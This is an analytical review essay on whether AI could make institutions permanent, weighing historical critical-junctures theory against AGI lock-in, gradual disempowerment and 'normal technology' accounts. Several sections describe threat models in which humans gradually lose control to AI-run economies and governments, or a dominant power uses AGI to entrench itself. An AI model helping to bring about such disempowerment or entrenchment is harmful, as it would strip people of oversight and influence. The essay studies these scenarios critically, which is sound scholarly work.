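Critical junctures could stop occurring because nothing ever disturbed the institution, or because the institution survived every disturbance. If a serious shock came once a century, an institution with a 90 percent chance of surviving each one would have about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten and about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving a hundred. Over a million years, an institution would face 10,000 shocks. To have an even chance of surviving them all, its chance of failing in each one could be no more than about 1 in 14,400. By comparison, a large share of national constitutions don't survive a single coup or military defeat.

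Finnveden and colleagues also describe a less rigid form of permanence, in which an institution can be changed only by a few processes that its founders approve of, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Laws, leaders and policies could then change completely, and only the procedure for changing them would be permanent. Critical junctures would still occur, but none could abolish that procedure.

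This is easier to reconcile with the historical record than a frozen society. The constitutions that last longest tend to be fairly easy to amend. Carvalho begins with Edmund Burke's remark that a state with no means of changing cannot preserve itself. But someone would still have to decide whether a given change had followed the procedure, and a ruler who controlled that decision could make almost any change look legitimate.

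MacAskill doesn't predict a complete end to junctures either. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that the variance in how good the future could be will fall by about a third this century, which would leave most of what matters about the future undecided in 2100.

### Three other ways to classify AI

Other writers who expect AI to affect institutions deeply do not say it will make them permanent. They disagree about how many turning points there will be and how quickly change will come.

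#### A juncture that makes countries more different

In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) treat AI as a critical juncture like the Black Death in Acemoglu and Robinson's account. They expect AI to widen existing differences between countries' institutions.

They give four reasons. AI affects many sectors in different ways, so governments will adapt different institutions depending on which sectors they care about. The technology also moves much faster than the law, so older laws determine how countries first respond. For example, a 2024 study found that American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because specific laws covered only copyright. China adopted rules on deepfakes in 2022, but officials often applied them poorly.

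Access to AI is also unequal. The United States and China have more than 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputing performance, while 2.2 billion people are not online. Finally, governments disagree about what AI is. The United Arab Emirates saw AI as a route to industrialization and appointed the world's first AI minister. Britain was more worried about serious harm and set up an institute to test the most advanced models.

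Nagar and Eaves expect the most divergence if capabilities grow quickly and stay concentrated in a few countries. If capabilities grow slowly and spread fast, governments will have time to copy one another, and the outcome may look more like the response to the internet.

Their account fits the historical template better than any other, and it makes a prediction that researchers could check within a few decades. It is also the hardest to reconcile with a permanent world order, since countries with increasingly different institutions would keep competing and might find it harder to agree on a common one. But their most divergent scenario concentrates AI in a few countries, which could help one of them become dominant.

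The paper's claim that AI "will certainly" present another critical juncture if models keep improving as they have is too strong. Nobody can yet know whether the differences the paper describes will leave a legacy. Some of them also have constant causes. If a country regulates AI differently because it has few chips and poor internet access, the difference may disappear when those conditions do.

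#### A loss of control without a juncture

Kulveit and colleagues describe a path with no decisive moment. Firms hand work and decisions to AI because competitors that do so are more profitable. Governments do the same to keep up with other states. As companies that rely on AI grow richer, they gain more influence over laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people. This is path dependence in Pierson's narrow sense, and like the Polya urn process, it can start without a dramatic event.

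Historical institutionalists who study gradual change would recognize most of the steps in the AI argument. Elections might continue as before while politicians relied on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law was, a change that Mahoney and Thelen would classify as drift.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the result effectively irreversible. People would continue to lack influence, but no particular institution would have to persist. Economies, governments and cultures run by AI could keep changing rapidly, and might even go through new critical junctures in which people had no part.

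The best historical part of the AI argument concerns a limit on how bad institutions have become. Past regimes committed terrible crimes, but they still depended on people, and those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Labor's share of American national income has been stable at around 60 percent for more than a century, which gives some idea of how much economies still depend on people. According to this argument, if that dependence ended, the limit would no longer apply, and institutions could reproduce themselves without people, even if nobody had planned it.

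Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people also notice what is happening to them and organize in response. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did so in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI during their 2023 labor dispute. Jedlička also expects responses to differ between countries. For example, the European Union's stronger worker protections might help it absorb job losses with less conflict. The result would be several paths, some of them reversible.

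Jedlička is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* pays too little attention to opposition. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would coordinate to stop the process, and argue that economic pressure would spread into politics and culture and weaken any such effort. But this assumes that the pressure would be stronger than the opposition it provoked. Jedlička also imagines workers and businesses that depend on AI forming a bloc to defend it, which would be a familiar kind of self-reinforcement.

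The historical examples offer only limited support for Jedlička's argument. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes can succeed because employers need workers, and revolts can succeed partly because soldiers may refuse to shoot. If AI removed the need for both workers and soldiers, past resistance would be a poor guide to whether future resistance could succeed. Opposition would therefore have its best chance while governments and firms still needed people.

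#### A normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for continuity in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and deciding to adopt them. Each has its own speed limit, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They also expect people and organizations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

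If they are right, AI may strengthen some mechanisms of reproduction, but people will have time to see the effects and change course. They present this as the most likely kind of outcome and decline to predict what will follow the world they describe.

Their later work states the exceptions more clearly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and take self-improvement seriously, but expect human and organizational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. They report rapid progress on research tasks that are easy to check, but in initial tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They see existing institutions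 as an important source of stability, but also as in need of serious reform.

Slow adoption is a good reply to the claim that a few years of rapid change will settle everything, but a weaker one to *AGI and Lock-in*, whose argument requires only human-level AI and sets no deadline. If the kind of institution the paper describes is feasible, people could build it a century after AGI arrives. Gradual disempowerment could also happen under slow adoption, because decades of small changes may give people time to respond without any single event that prompts them to do so.

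### Whether past impermanence is evidence against a break

Every institution so far either has ended or is far less than a million years old. Whether this is evidence against the AI argument depends on what someone who accepted the argument would have expected to see.

Finnveden and colleagues deny that the instability of past institutions is strong evidence against AI making institutions permanent. Mortal people with their own goals ran every earlier institution, and nearly all of those institutions had rivals. Someone who believed that AGI would make permanence possible would have expected institutions without AGI to fail, just as a skeptic would, so their failure does little to show who is right. The absence of any million-year institution is especially weak evidence, since states have existed for only a few thousand years.

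MacAskill uses the analogy of a roulette wheel. The ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot, so a long period of change can still be followed by permanent rest.

The roulette analogy assumes part of what MacAskill needs to show. A roulette ball comes to rest because friction slows it and nobody spins the wheel again. In societies, conflicts of interest keep producing change, and some institutions create the pressures that later undermine them. The dispute is over whether AI would remove these sources of change.

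The variety of ways in which institutions have ended is also a good reason to doubt that anyone can foresee all the dangers. Suppose an institution's yearly risk of ending is 2 percent, and the four causes of instability that Finnveden and colleagues discuss account for 95 percent of that risk. Removing all four would leave a risk of 0.1 percent a year, and half of such institutions would still end within about 700 years. For an institution to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the four causes would have to account for all but about one part in 29,000 of the original risk. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete, and they rely on a dominant institution being able to detect and counter new threats as they arise.

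The impermanence of past institutions is therefore weak evidence that permanence is impossible, but a stronger reason not to be confident that a particular design would achieve it. The historical record would be stronger evidence if institutions run largely by AI existed and were failing at the usual rate, and weaker evidence if they were lasting much longer than other institutions founded at the same time.

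MacAskill relies on history to show that people will try to make their power last. One of his examples is the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. The church had permanently eliminated a rival, but less than two centuries later the Reformation ended its religious monopoly in Western Europe.
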